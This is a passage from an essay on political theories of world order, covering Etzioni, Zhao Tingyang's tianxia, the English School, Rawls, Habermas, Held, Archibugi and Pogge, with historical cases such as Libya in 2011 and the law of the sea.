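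After the attacks of September 2001, the United States acted as what Etzioni called a semi-empire. He thought it could not keep this up alone, because other countries would resist a power they regarded as illegitimate. But nearly every government wanted protection from terrorists and the spread of nuclear weapons, so the American-led coalition against terrorism could grow into a permanent "global safety authority". As more countries took part in its decisions, more would accept them. Other authorities could follow for health, the environment and other problems that cross borders. Security came first for the same reason that a new state has to stop people killing one another before it can do much else.

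Etzioni also expected a moral dialogue across borders. He thought Western societies had something to learn about order and obligation, and many Asian and Muslim societies about individual rights. He rejected the ideas that Western values should simply spread and that civilisations are bound to clash. As people argued over these questions in the press, in churches and in campaigns, he expected their views to move towards a common middle. The shared tasks would produce institutions, and the values formed through dialogue would let people see those institutions as their own.

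In a 2009 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Etzioni offered the Proliferation Security Initiative as a model. The United States and ten other countries had started it in 2003 to stop ships and aircraft from carrying materials for weapons of mass destruction. More than a hundred governments have since endorsed it, and they share intelligence and hold joint exercises, the sort of cooperation he had in mind. But after two decades the initiative has no founding treaty, no secretariat and no authority over anyone, and each government still decides for itself whether to stop a ship.

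The dialogue's record is also uneven. The campaign against landmines is among its strongest cases. Volunteers in many countries changed what governments thought acceptable and won a treaty banning the weapons in 1997. Most states joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving. Their governments apparently still thought landmines were cruel, but they had come to fear an invasion more, and there was no safety authority to reassure them.

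This supports Etzioni's claim that security has to come first, but it counts against his hope that security cooperation will turn into community by itself. Cooperation against terrorism also depends on having an enemy, and governments often disagree about who that is. One may accept as an exile someone whom another calls a terrorist. Etzioni himself had warned, in writing about the EU, that a union cannot go on for long with common institutions that are far more developed than its common loyalties. It must either build the loyalties or scale back the institutions. By that standard, his safety authority would be in trouble early, because it would start with the most coercive tasks and the weakest loyalties.

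Etzioni said clearly who would enforce the rules, which the popes mostly did not. The United States and its allies would do so at first, then gradually share control with more and more states. The risk is that these strong states would enforce the rules without going on to share control.

### Zhao Tingyang's "all under heaven"

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks that the earth has many states but is not yet a political world. In *The Tianxia System* (2005) and *All under Heaven* (2016), he describes the United Nations as a place where governments bargain over national interests, and argues that no institution takes the perspective of the world as a whole. His alternative is based on *tianxia*, an old Chinese term that literally means "all under heaven". He gives it three senses: the whole earth, the hearts of all its people, and an institution that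 orders the world for everyone's benefit. He thinks a political world exists only when all three coincide.

Zhao's historical model is the Zhou dynasty, which came to power in northern China about three thousand years ago. In his account, the Zhou were a small people who had defeated a much larger power but could not control all the others by force, so they had to design a system that others would prefer to join rather than fight. The Zhou king looked after common affairs, while the other states ran their own. The system was in principle open to everyone, so there were no permanent foreigners or enemies, which Zhao calls having "no outside".

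Zhao's communitarian premise is that coexistence comes before existence. People and states become what they are through their relations with others, so it is a mistake to begin, as Hobbes did, with separate parties who each want as much as they can get. Rational parties would first try to minimise hostility between them. Zhao turns this into a stricter test than the economists' Pareto improvement, in which at least one party gains and none loses. In what he calls a Confucian improvement, each party gains only if the others gain too. A trade agreement that enriches one country and leaves its neighbour as it was would pass the first test but fail the second, since the neighbour gains nothing and might become envious or afraid as the gap grows.

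The test is attractive, but it would be very hard to govern by. A limit on carbon emissions or weapons leaves some countries worse off, at least for some years, and any of them could object under this test. Zhao could reply that they all gain once they count the disaster avoided. But someone would then have to judge how likely the disaster was, and Zhao says little about who that should be. He measures legitimacy by the people's hearts but does not trust elections to reveal them, and would rather have leaders observe the general trend of opinion.

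William Callahan, a scholar of Chinese politics, made this gap central to his reply, "Chinese Visions of World Order: Post-hegemonic or a New Hegemony?" (2008). Hegemony here means that one power dominates and sets the terms for the rest. Callahan argued that Zhao puts order above freedom and elite rule above democracy and human rights. He also thought that a system with no outside has no place for people who want to remain different, since it can include them only by converting them. The historian Ge Zhaoguang has objected that the historical *tianxia* drew a sharp line between the civilised centre and the barbarians around it, and that its rulers often extended it by war.

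Zhao answers that a new *tianxia* would belong to everyone, and that China would have no special right to lead it. Callahan's objection holds even if Zhao is sincere, because where people cannot vote, appeal or leave, power goes to whoever claims to know what is in their hearts. The complaint that *tianxia* has no outside is weaker, since the same would be true of Benedict's world authority or any other world government. They differ in whether people inside could contest a decision and remove the officials who made it, and Benedict at least required the authority to be under law.

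### The Chinese government's "shared future"

The Chinese government's phrase "a community with a shared future for mankind" sounds like Zhao's theory, and commentators often treat the two as one, but their content differs. Hu Jintao used the phrase in his report to the Communist Party congress in 2012. His successor, Xi Jinping, made it a standing theme of foreign policy, and it entered China's constitution in 2018. Callahan's article came out before any of this, so he was objecting to Zhao's theory rather than the slogan.

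Zhao regards the system of sovereign states as the problem, but the Chinese government defends it. In its 2023 white paper on the shared future, the government stresses the equality of sovereign states, non-interference in their internal affairs and the central role of the United Nations, and describes a world of lasting peace, common prosperity and mutual respect between civilisations. Chinese diplomats use the same language when they propose international rules for AI. The members of this community would not have to share very much. They are states bound by their existing treaties, and the only enforcer is the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

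The official doctrine creates no new authority that China could capture, but it also gives members no new way to challenge a powerful state's reading of their common interests, so the worry about hegemony remains in a different form. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled against most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China refused to accept the ruling. Other governments have become wary of the doctrine's vocabulary. In 2020 Britain, the United States, India and several others objected to the words "shared vision of a common future" in a draft United Nations declaration because they thought the words echoed the Chinese phrase. They were concerned about who had been using the words and who might later claim to define them, not about the literal meaning, which hardly anyone could dispute.

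## A society of states under common law

In 2020 Britain, India and China could not agree on a phrase about humanity's common future, but they kept exchanging ambassadors and trading under the same treaties. Some theorists argue that states can belong to one association without wanting the same future, so long as they accept the same law. Many of these theorists belong to the English School, whose scholars have argued since the 1950s that states can form a society with no government above them. They regard a world government as unnecessary and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as something that could disguise imperial ambitions.

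### What makes a system of states a society

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar, wrote the school's best-known book, *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He used "anarchy" to mean the absence of a government, not disorder.

Bull said that states form a system when each has to consider what the others may do. This is similar to the thin sense of "society" that covers people who merely interact. Bull reserved the word "society" for states that recognize some common interests, accept common rules and take part in common institutions. The Spaniards and the Aztecs were in one system as soon as Cortés landed, but they acknowledged no common rules.

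Bull thought that every society must give its members some security against violence, some confidence that others will keep their promises and some stability of possession. A government helps to provide these within a country, and Bull credited five institutions with providing them between countries. By institutions he meant settled practices rather than organisations, and the five were the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war and the great powers' management of common affairs. He included war because states had used it to enforce their rights and to stop any one of them from conquering the rest, and because they had accepted limits on who could fight, for what causes and by what means.

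These institutions can work against one another. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided parts of Poland among themselves so that none would gain on the others. They preserved the balance of power by violating the independence of another member of the society. Bull accepted that the balance sometimes required states to break the law. But he thought the law depended on the balance, since a state that could overpower all the others could ignore the law.

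Bull also gave two reasons not to extend Hobbes's argument from individuals to states. The first, which he took from Spinoza, is that an enemy can kill a person in his sleep, whereas a state can keep watch at all hours. The second is that states are far less equal than people, so the strongest can keep some order among the rest. Nuclear weapons weaken the first reason, because a country can now destroy another within hours even if the other is on guard.

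Humphreys (2017), in *Bull's political vision*, stresses that Bull's judgements were provisional. Bull called the book "an implicit defence of the states system", but he thought that international society was only precariously established in world politics, and he judged its prospects up to the year 2000. Since then, Humphreys notes, cities, companies and campaign groups have begun to set their own climate standards, though the states system remains the main means of governing cyberspace.

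Bull's society has members and rules, but it hardly meets the definition of a political association. A balance of power is not a public procedure, and a state that goes to war usually judges its own case. If states do form a political association, they must do so through their law.

### Law for states that want different things

In *Law, Morality, and the Relations of States* (1983), Terry Nardin applied Oakeshott's distinction between civil and enterprise association to states. He called an enterprise association "purposive" and a civil one "practical", because the members of a civil association are united by shared practices, such as the rules about territory, treaties and envoys. *Ethics of coexistence* (1988), an article on Nardin's theory, explains that the two kinds differ in whether their members have a common purpose at all, not in how much they cooperate.

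The case for putting practices first is roughly that an association based on a common end includes only the states that share it, and lasts only while they do. But states that share no ends still meet at borders, at sea and in markets, and need to know what each may do there. Only rules that favour no particular end can bind them all. Purposive associations depend on such rules too, because states create alliances and trade zones by treaty, and a treaty is worth little unless the parties already accept that agreements bind them.

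The last step also counts against the popular idea that international law binds states only because they consented to it. Nardin (2000), in *International pluralism and the rule of law*, points out that an earlier rule has to give consent its force. According to *Ethics of coexistence*, his model is the common law, and he traces international law's authority to custom. If that authority came from consent or usefulness, each state could decide in each case whether to obey.

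Even states that break the rules often talk as though the rules had authority. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's government told the International Court of Justice that the hostages were a secondary matter beside decades of American interference in Iran. It did not argue that seizing embassies is permissible. *Ethics of coexistence* finds that governments generally plead exceptional circumstances when they blatantly violate diplomatic immunity. This is some evidence that they accept the practice of immunity, although excuses are easy to make.

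Realists object that without a superior authority there is no real law between states, only the policies of the strong. In *Theorizing the International Rule of Law*, Nardin divides this objection into two claims. The first is that law needs a legislature and an enforcer, which the society of states lacks. He can reply, with some of the legal theorists he discusses, that common rules count as law if states apply them consistently and impartially enough, whatever institutions they use. The second is that all law, even inside a country, is a tool of policy. He replies that some rules limit the means by which anyone may pursue any policy. Nardin is defending the idea of international law, and he grants that states may be far from living by it.

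Equal membership can also mean little in practice. *Ethics of coexistence* objects that desperate poverty leaves a state with rights it cannot exercise. The World Trade Organization settles disputes under rules that apply to all its members, but in its first twenty-five years Bangladesh was the only least developed country to bring a case. If poverty keeps some states from taking part, the others have a reason to help them as fellow members of the association, rather than out of charity or fear of unrest.

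### The law of the sea, read in two ways

The tribunal that ruled against China in 2016 applied the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states adopted in 1982. On a civil reading, the convention mostly settles who has authority where. Each coastal state controls fishing within 200 nautical miles of its shore. Beyond that, a boat is normally subject only to the state whose flag it flies. On a purposive reading, these rules are means to ends such as conserving fish.

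In March 1995 Canadian patrol boats chased a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, just outside Canada's 200-mile limit, fired warning shots and arrested the captain. Canada's cod had already collapsed, and its government feared that European fleets would wipe out the turbot too, which swim across that limit. On the purposive reading, Canada was serving the purpose of the law of the sea, since a boundary that lets fleets wipe out a stock defeats the aim of conservation. On the civil reading, Canada had no authority over a Spanish-flagged ship on the high seas, even if it was right about the threat to the turbot. Neither country had yet ratified the convention, but this rule was also long-standing custom.

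On a civil reading, states can still change the rules. Later that year governments adopted a separate agreement on fish stocks that cross the 200-mile limit. It lets inspectors from one member board another's fishing boats on the high seas under an agreed procedure. Canada's action probably hastened the agreement, which is a difficulty for the view that states should always wait for the procedure. But if Canada may board a foreign trawler without such a procedure to protect turbot, other states may board ships for aims that Canada would like much less.

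One part of the convention does set up an enterprise, which is to manage the minerals of the deep seabed for the benefit of humanity. This part also provides for a mining organisation called the Enterprise. The United States has stayed out of the convention, largely because it objects to this part, but it accepts the rules on navigation as customary law. A country can decline to join a project without denying that it lives under common law with the states that did join.

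### Nardin's three models

Nardin's three forms of civil association beyond the state differ in who their members are. In the cosmopolitan form, individuals everywhere are citizens under a single system of law. This would be a world state, which he finds imaginable but improbable.

In the international model, states take the place of citizens, and international law governs their relations. This model is Bull's society of states with law at the centre. A state can belong to it regardless of how it treats its own people.

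The third model, the civil confederation, is a civil association whose members are themselves civil associations. Law must govern both relations between the member states and each government's conduct at home. Nardin finds that the European Union partly achieves this. A civil confederation that included every country would still not be a world state, because national and international law would remain separate systems. Its members would not all have to be democracies. Nardin holds that the rule of law restrains majorities as well as autocrats, and that undemocratic procedures can produce laws that protect people's freedom to pursue their own ends.

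A cosmopolitan might object that such a confederation would contain many national debates and a conversation among diplomats, but no worldwide public debate. Nardin replies that people can argue about laws they do not live under, as they do when they criticise other countries' laws. They also argue about the treaties their own country has joined, and can argue about any law above the member states that those treaties produce. That argument may gradually change which communities they feel part of. Nardin sees the endless quarrel over what the European Union should become as evidence of a lively European public, though some critics take it as a sign that Europe has no real public.

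The 2012 campaign against ACTA, a treaty on counterfeiting and copyright, shows the kind of debate he has in mind. People in Poland, Germany and many other countries marched against the treaty, and the European Parliament then rejected it. The marchers, though, could appeal to an elected assembly above the states, which a confederation need not have. He complains that theorists of global democracy detach discussion from decisions, but part of his own reply does the same, since a Canadian who denounces another country's laws isn't taking part in any procedure that could change them.

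### Why networks cannot replace law

Some writers think governance by networks of officials, experts, companies and campaign groups can take the place of a world state and much formal law. The American international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter prefers networks of national officials to a world government, provided that the networks are accountable and treat their members as equals. One such network is the Basel Committee, where officials from a dozen rich countries agreed in 1988 on how much capital banks should hold. The agreement had no legal force, but more than a hundred countries adopted it, most of which had no seat on the committee.

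Nardin rejects governance of this kind as a substitute for law. Networks can serve managers and investors at the expense of the common good, and drug dealers and terrorists also use them. He also thinks that the idea of governance lumps governments together with private bodies that governments ought to regulate, which makes it hard to tell who has a right to coerce whom. Separate regimes for banking, trade or the environment have no common procedure for reconciling their rules, and powerful states gain from the confusion. His most basic objection is that theorists of governance treat rules as tools of policy, so that people can argue about whether a rule works but not about whether anyone has the right to impose it on them.

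This is a stronger objection to networks that replace law than to networks that work under it. Banks had to follow the Basel standards only once national authorities had put them into effect, and any country could refuse. But refusing was risky for a country whose banks wanted to do business abroad, so the formal right to refuse protected countries outside the committee less than it seemed to.

### Rawls's society of peoples

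John Rawls was stricter than Bull about who could belong. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he rejected a world state because he thought it would become a despotism or break down in civil wars. He described instead a society whose members are "peoples". He avoided the word "states" because a state, as traditionally understood, may go to war for its own interests and treat its subjects as it likes, and he thought a just law could allow neither.

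Rawls derived the law from a thought experiment in which representatives of liberal peoples choose rules for relations between their peoples without knowing how large, rich or strong their own people is. He thought they would choose familiar principles, under which peoples are free and equal, keep their treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, fight only in self-defence and within limits on how they wage war, honour human rights, and help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a decent political order.

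Rawls also included "decent" peoples, who are not liberal but have no aggressive aims and respect basic human rights, including freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. Their judges and officials sincerely believe that the law serves a common good, and their governments consult the groups in society before making decisions. In Kazanistan, Rawls's imaginary example, only Muslims can hold high office, but followers of other religions can practise freely and are consulted. Rawls thought decent peoples would choose the same principles as liberal ones, and that excluding them would wound their self-respect and might discourage reform.

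Rawls calls aggressive states and those that violate human rights "outlaws". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as allowing common institutions to condemn them and, in grave cases, to use sanctions or even military force. But he thought the members owed assistance to societies too burdened to govern themselves well, and he gave a peaceful dictatorship that honours human rights the right to defend itself. Nardin's summary, that coercion rather than law regulates all states that are not well-ordered, is therefore too blunt.

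Someone has to judge who is decent, and such judgements have a discouraging history. Nardin recounts that by the end of the eighteenth century, Europeans admitted other peoples to their community of states only if they embraced European laws and institutions, and applied an imperial law to the rest. Rawls's test is much less parochial, but existing members would still judge applicants, as they would in the coalition of democracies that some people propose for AI. A strict test also leaves the law weakest between members and outlaws, where war is most likely. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting their nuclear weapons although neither thought the other decent, and a society like Bull's could include both.

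### Whether the law of states protects tyrants

A society that admits every state includes tyrannies, and a rule against intervention can protect them. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 and drove out the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people. In autumn 1979 the UN General Assembly voted to let the ousted regime keep Cambodia's seat. Some governments voted this way out of Cold War loyalty, and others because they did not want to reward an invasion.

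Nardin replies that the rule against intervention and its exceptions have the same moral foundation. States should respect one another's independence, but independence does not give a government the right to violate the basic rights of its own people. Everyone has a duty to help others when they can do so without sacrificing too much or violating anyone's basic rights. He derives from this a duty to protect innocent people from violence, which can justify outsiders' use of force against gross abuses. He concedes that international law has sometimes forbidden such help, but answers that states can change the law.

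At a UN summit in 2005, governments accepted that they could act together through the Security Council when a state manifestly fails to protect its people from genocide or similar crimes. They did not let each state decide this alone, which matters because a state could use a false accusation to justify a war. In 2022, Russia justified its invasion of Ukraine partly by accusing Ukraine of genocide in the Donbas, without producing credible evidence.

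The exception also covers only the worst crimes. An ordinary dictator keeps a seat at the United Nations and, as the philosopher Thomas Pogge has argued, the recognised power to sell the country's oil and borrow in its name. Rawls's society could deny such rulers membership, but would need further measures to stop anyone from buying the oil. The reply therefore answers the objection about massacres better than the one about everyday tyranny.

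### Individuals without standing

If states are the members, a person whose own government mistreats her may have nowhere else to turn. Ulas's asylum seeker was in this position, with no voice in a league of states. Rawls's society of peoples has a similar problem. A Christian in Kazanistan who wants to be a government minister has no claim that other peoples may enforce, because Rawls did not count equal political rights among the human rights that bind every people. Cosmopolitan critics think he should have started from individuals rather than peoples.

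Defenders of a society of states can reply that states can give individuals standing by treaty. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals against their own governments, and since 1998 every country under its authority has had to accept such complaints. Nardin notes that in the European Union, courts above the state can uphold human rights and protect minorities. In a civil confederation, people would also have courts at home that bind their own government, so they would depend less on foreign judges.

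However, standing that comes from a treaty can end when the treaty stops applying to a state. The Council of Europe, the human rights court's parent organisation, expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. The court can still hear complaints about what Russia did up to 16 September that year, but Russians have no right to complain to it about anything their government has done since.

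## Cosmopolitan order without a world state

Cosmopolitans hold that every person is an equal unit of moral concern. On this view, Russians should not have lost the protection of the European Court of Human Rights because of what their government did in Ukraine. People should have rights against their government whether or not it belongs to an international organisation. A world state could give them those rights, but many cosmopolitans do not want one. They seek an order in which individuals are members in their own right and no single authority has the final say over everything.

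The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) designed a cosmopolitan order without a world state. He held that a law is legitimate only if the people who must obey it can also see themselves as its authors, through public debate and elections. From the mid-1990s he worried that governments were increasingly settling questions in international bodies that lacked such debate and elections.

### A constitution without a state

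Habermas (2005), in *A Political Constitution for the Pluralist World Society?*, tried to escape Kant's choice between a world republic and a loose league. He thought Kant's own assumptions had created this choice. Kant took revolutionary France as his model, where the people's sovereignty was supposed to be indivisible, although the United States had already divided it between two levels of government. Kant also expected constitutions to come from revolutions, and nobody could imagine a revolution happening everywhere at once. Governments have since shown that they can build common institutions gradually through treaties.

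Habermas thought Kant's main mistake was to assume that only a state can have a constitution. *Does the Constitutionalization of International Law Still Have a Chance?* defines a state as a hierarchy of offices with the capacity to exercise political power. A constitution sets up an association of equals by laying down the rights they grant one another. France has both, but Habermas saw no reason why a world constitution must come with a world state.

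Habermas distinguished two traditions of constitution-making. In the republican tradition of the French and American revolutions, a people founds a new authority and gives it a constitution in the same act. In the liberal tradition, a constitution restrains powers that already exist. Precursors of the liberal tradition include the treaties in which early modern princes, nobles, churchmen and cities set limits on one another. These treaties did not require a people to found a new authority, so Habermas thought the liberal kind of constitution could suit a world of existing states.

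A cosmopolitan order would also develop in the opposite sequence from constitutional states, where kings had power first and constitutions later limited it. States already have a rudimentary constitution in international law, which recognises them as equals, but they have no common body that can carry out decisions. Habermas therefore wanted to add some capacity to act on existing law, while stopping well short of a state. His best evidence was the European Union. Its law takes priority over national law, and its members generally obey it, although they keep control of the armies and the police.

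The old treaties between princes and cities did little for peasants, however, and a constitution that only balances existing powers could do as little for ordinary people today. Habermas saw this danger and wrote that liberal constitutions beyond the state would be no more than "a hegemonic legal facade" unless they stayed connected, at least indirectly, to democratic politics inside states. Much of his design is meant to keep that connection.

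### Three levels

Habermas assigned different tasks to three levels because he thought they needed different amounts of democracy.

| Level | Tasks | Who decides | Who pays and enforces | Where legitimacy comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World organisation (a reformed United Nations) | Peace and basic human rights | A reformed Security Council, subject to an international court | Member states, which keep the troops and most of the money | Worldwide condemnation of aggression and atrocities; procedures that democracies have already tested |
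| Negotiation among large powers | Energy, environment, finance, trade | Regional unions and very large states, by compromise | Each power within its own territory | Elections and parliaments inside each power; a fair balance between them |
| States | Law and order, civil rights, democratic politics | National governments and parliaments | National taxes, police and armies | National democracy |

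Both persons and states belong to the world organisation. States give up the right to go to war except in urgent self-defence, and accept that the organisation may protect people against their own government. Habermas wanted the organisation to treat like cases alike, which the present Security Council does not do. He also wanted the larger members to hold military units in reserve for it. The UN Charter of 1945 provided for something similar, but no state has signed an agreement to put its troops at the Council's disposal.

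Habermas thought the world organisation could manage with little democracy because its tasks are few and mostly negative. People who share no religion or political culture still react with the same outrage to a massacre. This is close to Walzer's thin morality, but Habermas went further. He held that this shared outrage, together with fair procedures, is enough to make the organisation's decisions legitimate, because the organisation mainly applies rules that everyone already accepts.

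Habermas was content to let networks of officials handle technical matters such as telecommunications standards, but not climate and trade policy, which distribute gains and losses. Against Slaughter's case for accountable networks, he asked whom the officials answer to when they agree to something their own voters would reject, and who decides what is in everyone's interest when the negotiators are so unequal. He did not accept the comparison with central banks, which voters leave to experts, because trade rules can reshape a whole economy and the World Trade Organization has no legislature that could correct its judges. He also objected to leaving such questions to markets, because a government that gives up its means of intervening takes them away from its successors too.

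Habermas's remedy was to have a handful of negotiators, each answerable to voters and strong enough that the others could not dictate to it. In 2005 he thought only the United States was strong enough, though the European Union might become so. China is now strong enough too, but it has no competitive elections. A bargain between Europe and China would have democratic backing only on the European side, and Habermas did not explain how to make up for the lack of it on the Chinese side.

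### One decision, from the Council to the petrol pump

The 2011 war in Libya followed a path quite close to the one Habermas described. When Muammar Gaddafi's forces began killing protesters, the Security Council imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of Gaddafi and his family, and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. In March it authorised member states to use force to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour, and five, including Russia, China and Germany, abstained.

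The Council had no aircraft, so Britain, France, the United States and others sent theirs and paid for their own missions. Britain's House of Commons approved its country's part by 557 votes to 13, which is the kind of national backing Habermas meant, but President Obama did not ask Congress for a vote.

The war also created a problem for the middle level by stopping most of Libya's oil exports. In June the members of the International Energy Agency, nearly all rich importing countries, agreed to release 60 million barrels from their reserves to steady the market. Under Habermas's plan, regional unions would have negotiated over the shortage, so poorer importers would have had a strong union to bargain for them. The Council would also have had a duty to act in every case as grave as Libya's, and judges could have reviewed what it did. The International Criminal Court tries individuals and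 cannot overrule the Council.

The bombing went on until rebels killed Gaddafi in October. Russia and China complained that the Council had authorised the protection of civilians and that NATO had used this authorisation to overthrow a government. NATO's members answered that civilians would not be safe as long as Gaddafi's forces could attack them. The governments shared an outrage at massacres, but this could not settle their disagreement about what may be done to stop one.

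In *Global Governance Without Global Government?*, a book chapter on Habermas's plan, the American political theorist William Scheuerman argues that war and human rights are no less political than energy or finance, since hardly any question divides people more than when to fight. Everyone may accept the ban on genocide and still disagree about what it requires. Scheuerman concludes that a body with power over life and death needs at least as much democratic backing as a state does. The case of Libya supports his view that these questions are political. On the need for democratic backing, Habermas could reply that judges also decide grave and disputed cases without being elected. But national judges apply laws that an elected parliament can change, as Habermas himself had pointed out against the World Trade Organization, and the world organisation would have no such parliament above it.

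### Held and Archibugi's overlapping democracies

The British political theorist David Held and his Italian colleague Daniele Archibugi wanted more democracy at the global level than Habermas thought necessary. Their starting point was that decisions now regularly affect people who had no part in making them. In 1978, Austrians voted against opening their country's only nuclear power station. The Czech Republic later opened one at Temelín, roughly sixty kilometres from the Austrian border, and Austrians had no vote on it.

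Held and Archibugi, who call their answer cosmopolitan democracy, argue that people should have a say in the decisions that significantly affect them, through whatever body matches the scale of the problem. In *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), Held proposed regional parliaments, cross-border referendums, an elected world assembly and courts that could enforce rights against governments. The Austrians near Temelín might vote with their Czech neighbours on nuclear safety, with the rest of Europe on trade and with everyone on earth on the climate. They would belong to several political associations at once, and no single parliament would rule on everything.

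Before people can vote on a decision, someone must determine whom it affects. The fallout from Chernobyl reached sheep farms in Wales, so a referendum on a reactor might include one province or half a continent. Held could assign the question to a court, but whoever chooses the voters may also determine the result. This problem arises less often under Habermas's plan, because the voters come from existing states and regional unions.

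Held did not think these bodies would need a common culture. According to Scheuerman's *What Cosmopolitans Can Learn from Classical Realists*, Held thought a shared commitment to democracy would be enough, and that reformers could change institutions at "extraordinary speed" after a severe crisis, for example in global finance. Governments responded quickly to the 2008 financial crisis by turning the G20, until then a forum for finance ministers and central bankers, into a summit of presidents and prime ministers, but they created no new assembly for voters.

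Cosmopolitan democrats also differ from Habermas about force. Held wanted states to transfer a growing share of their military power to regional and global institutions, with demilitarisation as the eventual goal. Archibugi would divide coercive power among several holders and put it under the control of international courts. He describes the tasks of his global institutions as minimal. The institutions would regulate the use of force, monitor whether governments respect democracy and human rights, protect cultural diversity and help people to manage global problems together. Scheuerman considers these tasks far from minimal, and notes that Archibugi would have many more decisions made globally without adding to the means of enforcing them.

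### Pogge's dispersal of sovereignty

Thomas Pogge would also take power from states, but he would give some of it to smaller political units. In *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, Pogge (1992) argues that people are jointly responsible for the social arrangements they live under, and that global arrangements now have the most profound effect on living conditions. Anyone who cares about human rights therefore has to ask how authority is distributed across the world. He proposes to spread it over many nested territorial units, from the neighbourhood to the world. People would be citizens of every unit they live in, and no unit would be dominant as the state is now. Pogge expected this to reduce war, poverty, oppression and environmental damage, and to increase democracy.

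In a later essay, *Europa y una federación global* (1997), Pogge, much like Habermas, traces Kant's hesitation to an unsound belief that sovereignty is indivisible and treats the European Union as an example of the middle way Kant overlooked. But Habermas keeps a privileged place for states because they command force and hold elections. In Pogge's order, a state would be one unit among several, with no special claim on its citizens' loyalty.

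Spain shows how hard it can be to do without a dominant unit. Catalonia has its own parliament, police and budget, and Spain belongs to the European Union, so a resident of Barcelona already lives under several nested authorities. In 2017 the Catalan government held an independence referendum that Spain's constitutional court had suspended, and national police forced their way into polling stations. Later that month the Catalan parliament declared independence, and the Spanish government dismissed Catalonia's leaders and called new elections. Scheuerman argues that federal countries can divide powers safely because they can still gather superior force if a conflict becomes grave enough. Spain could do this too, although it is not formally a federation.

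Pogge can cite the European Union itself as a counterexample. Germany's constitutional court has claimed for decades that it may refuse to apply European law in some circumstances, while the EU's court claims final authority. In 2020 the German judges declared a ruling of the EU's court invalid. The European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany and closed them the next year, after the German government gave assurances about respecting European law. Nobody has settled which court is supreme, but the union has continued to function. An order can evidently leave the question of final authority open as long as both sides want to stay in it, whereas the Catalan government wanted to leave Spain.

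Pogge's position is hardest to defend when it comes to weapons of mass destruction. He wants a central authority to enforce their reduction and eventual elimination, because he considers the present situation much more dangerous than such an authority would be. Scheuerman doubts that any authority could disarm nuclear powers without becoming stronger than they are. Some philosophers argue more generally that all such middle ways end in a world state.

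### Borrowing force from states

Scheuerman's main objection to Habermas is also about power. He argues that a law can apply to everyone alike only if its enforcer does not depend too much on the parties it may have to restrain. Citizens of Burundi and the United States are supposed to have the same rights under Habermas's order. But a world organisation that relied on great powers for its troops could act against Burundi's government and not against the American or Chinese government. It would need considerable military strength of its own to treat these governments equally, and would then begin to look like a state.

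Scheuerman finds the same difficulty at the regional level. Habermas's regional powers are supposed to balance the United States, so some of them would need strong armies and a central command, which would in effect make them large states. France or Poland would then have roughly the standing of California or Delaware. Scheuerman criticises Habermas for promising the results of government without admitting how much government they would require, but he does not object to this outcome as such. He grants that Habermas's order may not need a single centralised world state, and he thinks the world may well need more government than it has.

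Habermas had already answered this in the 2005 essay, where he argued that the body that decides on force need not be the one that uses it. States can let the Security Council decide when force is lawful and lend their own forces to carry out the decision, just as members of the European Union apply laws made by a body much weaker than they are. He also expected states to learn by applying shared rules. A government may sign a rule for show, but as its officials, judges and voters get used to applying it, they come to see their country as a member of an organisation and not only as a rival of other states. Scheuerman takes this hope seriously, since Sweden and Japan could build nuclear weapons and have chosen not to, and a great power might likewise come to rule out some uses of its strength. He doubts that this will happen soon, because sovereignty gives great powers advantages they will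 not readily give up.

### When the lender is the offender

Relying on states to lend their armed forces works well enough against a weak offender. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council authorised other states to drive Iraqi forces out, and a coalition led by the United States did so within months.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was different. Russia vetoed the Security Council's draft resolution the next day. Habermas regarded the veto as the law of the stronger in legal form and wanted to reform the Council, but removing the veto would have changed less than it seems, because some states would still have had to send their armies against a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Ukraine's supporters had every right to help it defend itself, yet they chose to send weapons and money instead of troops. In a reformed order, the woman in Moscow would keep her rights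 whatever organisations her government had withdrawn from, but only Russia's police would be able to enforce them there.

Habermas's test case was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which he considered a clear violation of international law. He took some comfort that the United States had felt compelled to seek the Security Council's approval, and that the United Nations survived the war. When the Council would not approve, Germany and France refused to take part. States that lend their forces can also withhold them, so an offender has to fight with fewer allies and at greater expense. The United States had the means to do this, and it went ahead with the invasion.

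Courts in a powerful country can sometimes make their own government obey international law, which no foreign army would attempt. In 2006 the US Supreme Court ruled for Salim Hamdan, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, that the military tribunals President Bush had set up violated the Geneva Conventions and American military law. The government had to stop using those tribunals. This is the best evidence for Habermas's view that states can learn to apply international rules to themselves. But within four months Congress had authorised new tribunals and barred prisoners from invoking the conventions in court.

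So Habermas's answer to Scheuerman fails when the offender is a nuclear power without independent courts. If the offender has such courts, the answer succeeds only to the extent that judges, legislators and voters are willing to restrain their own government. Habermas came close to conceding this when he wrote that Kant's project could continue only if the United States returned to the internationalism it had embraced after the two world wars. His last public essay, published in November 2025, had a title that translates as "From Here We'll Need to Go It Alone". Pensky (2026), in *Jürgen Habermas*, describes it as a defence of European unity at a time when America's alliances were collapsing under the Trump administration. A united Europe with its own army could lend the United Nations the force that Washington withheld, but it would also be another power that nobody could easily compel.

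## The case that only a world state will do

Habermas wanted states to lend their forces to a world organisation, but states will do this only against an offender they dare to fight. Some philosophers conclude that the world needs an authority stronger than any state. Few scholars defended this idea during most of the Cold War, but in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Craig (2008) found that it was returning to mainstream thinking about international relations. Some defenders think that justice among all people requires a sovereign, and some want individuals to have rights and votes at a level above their own governments. Others doubt that humanity can survive while rival states hold nuclear weapons.

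### Whether justice needs a sovereign

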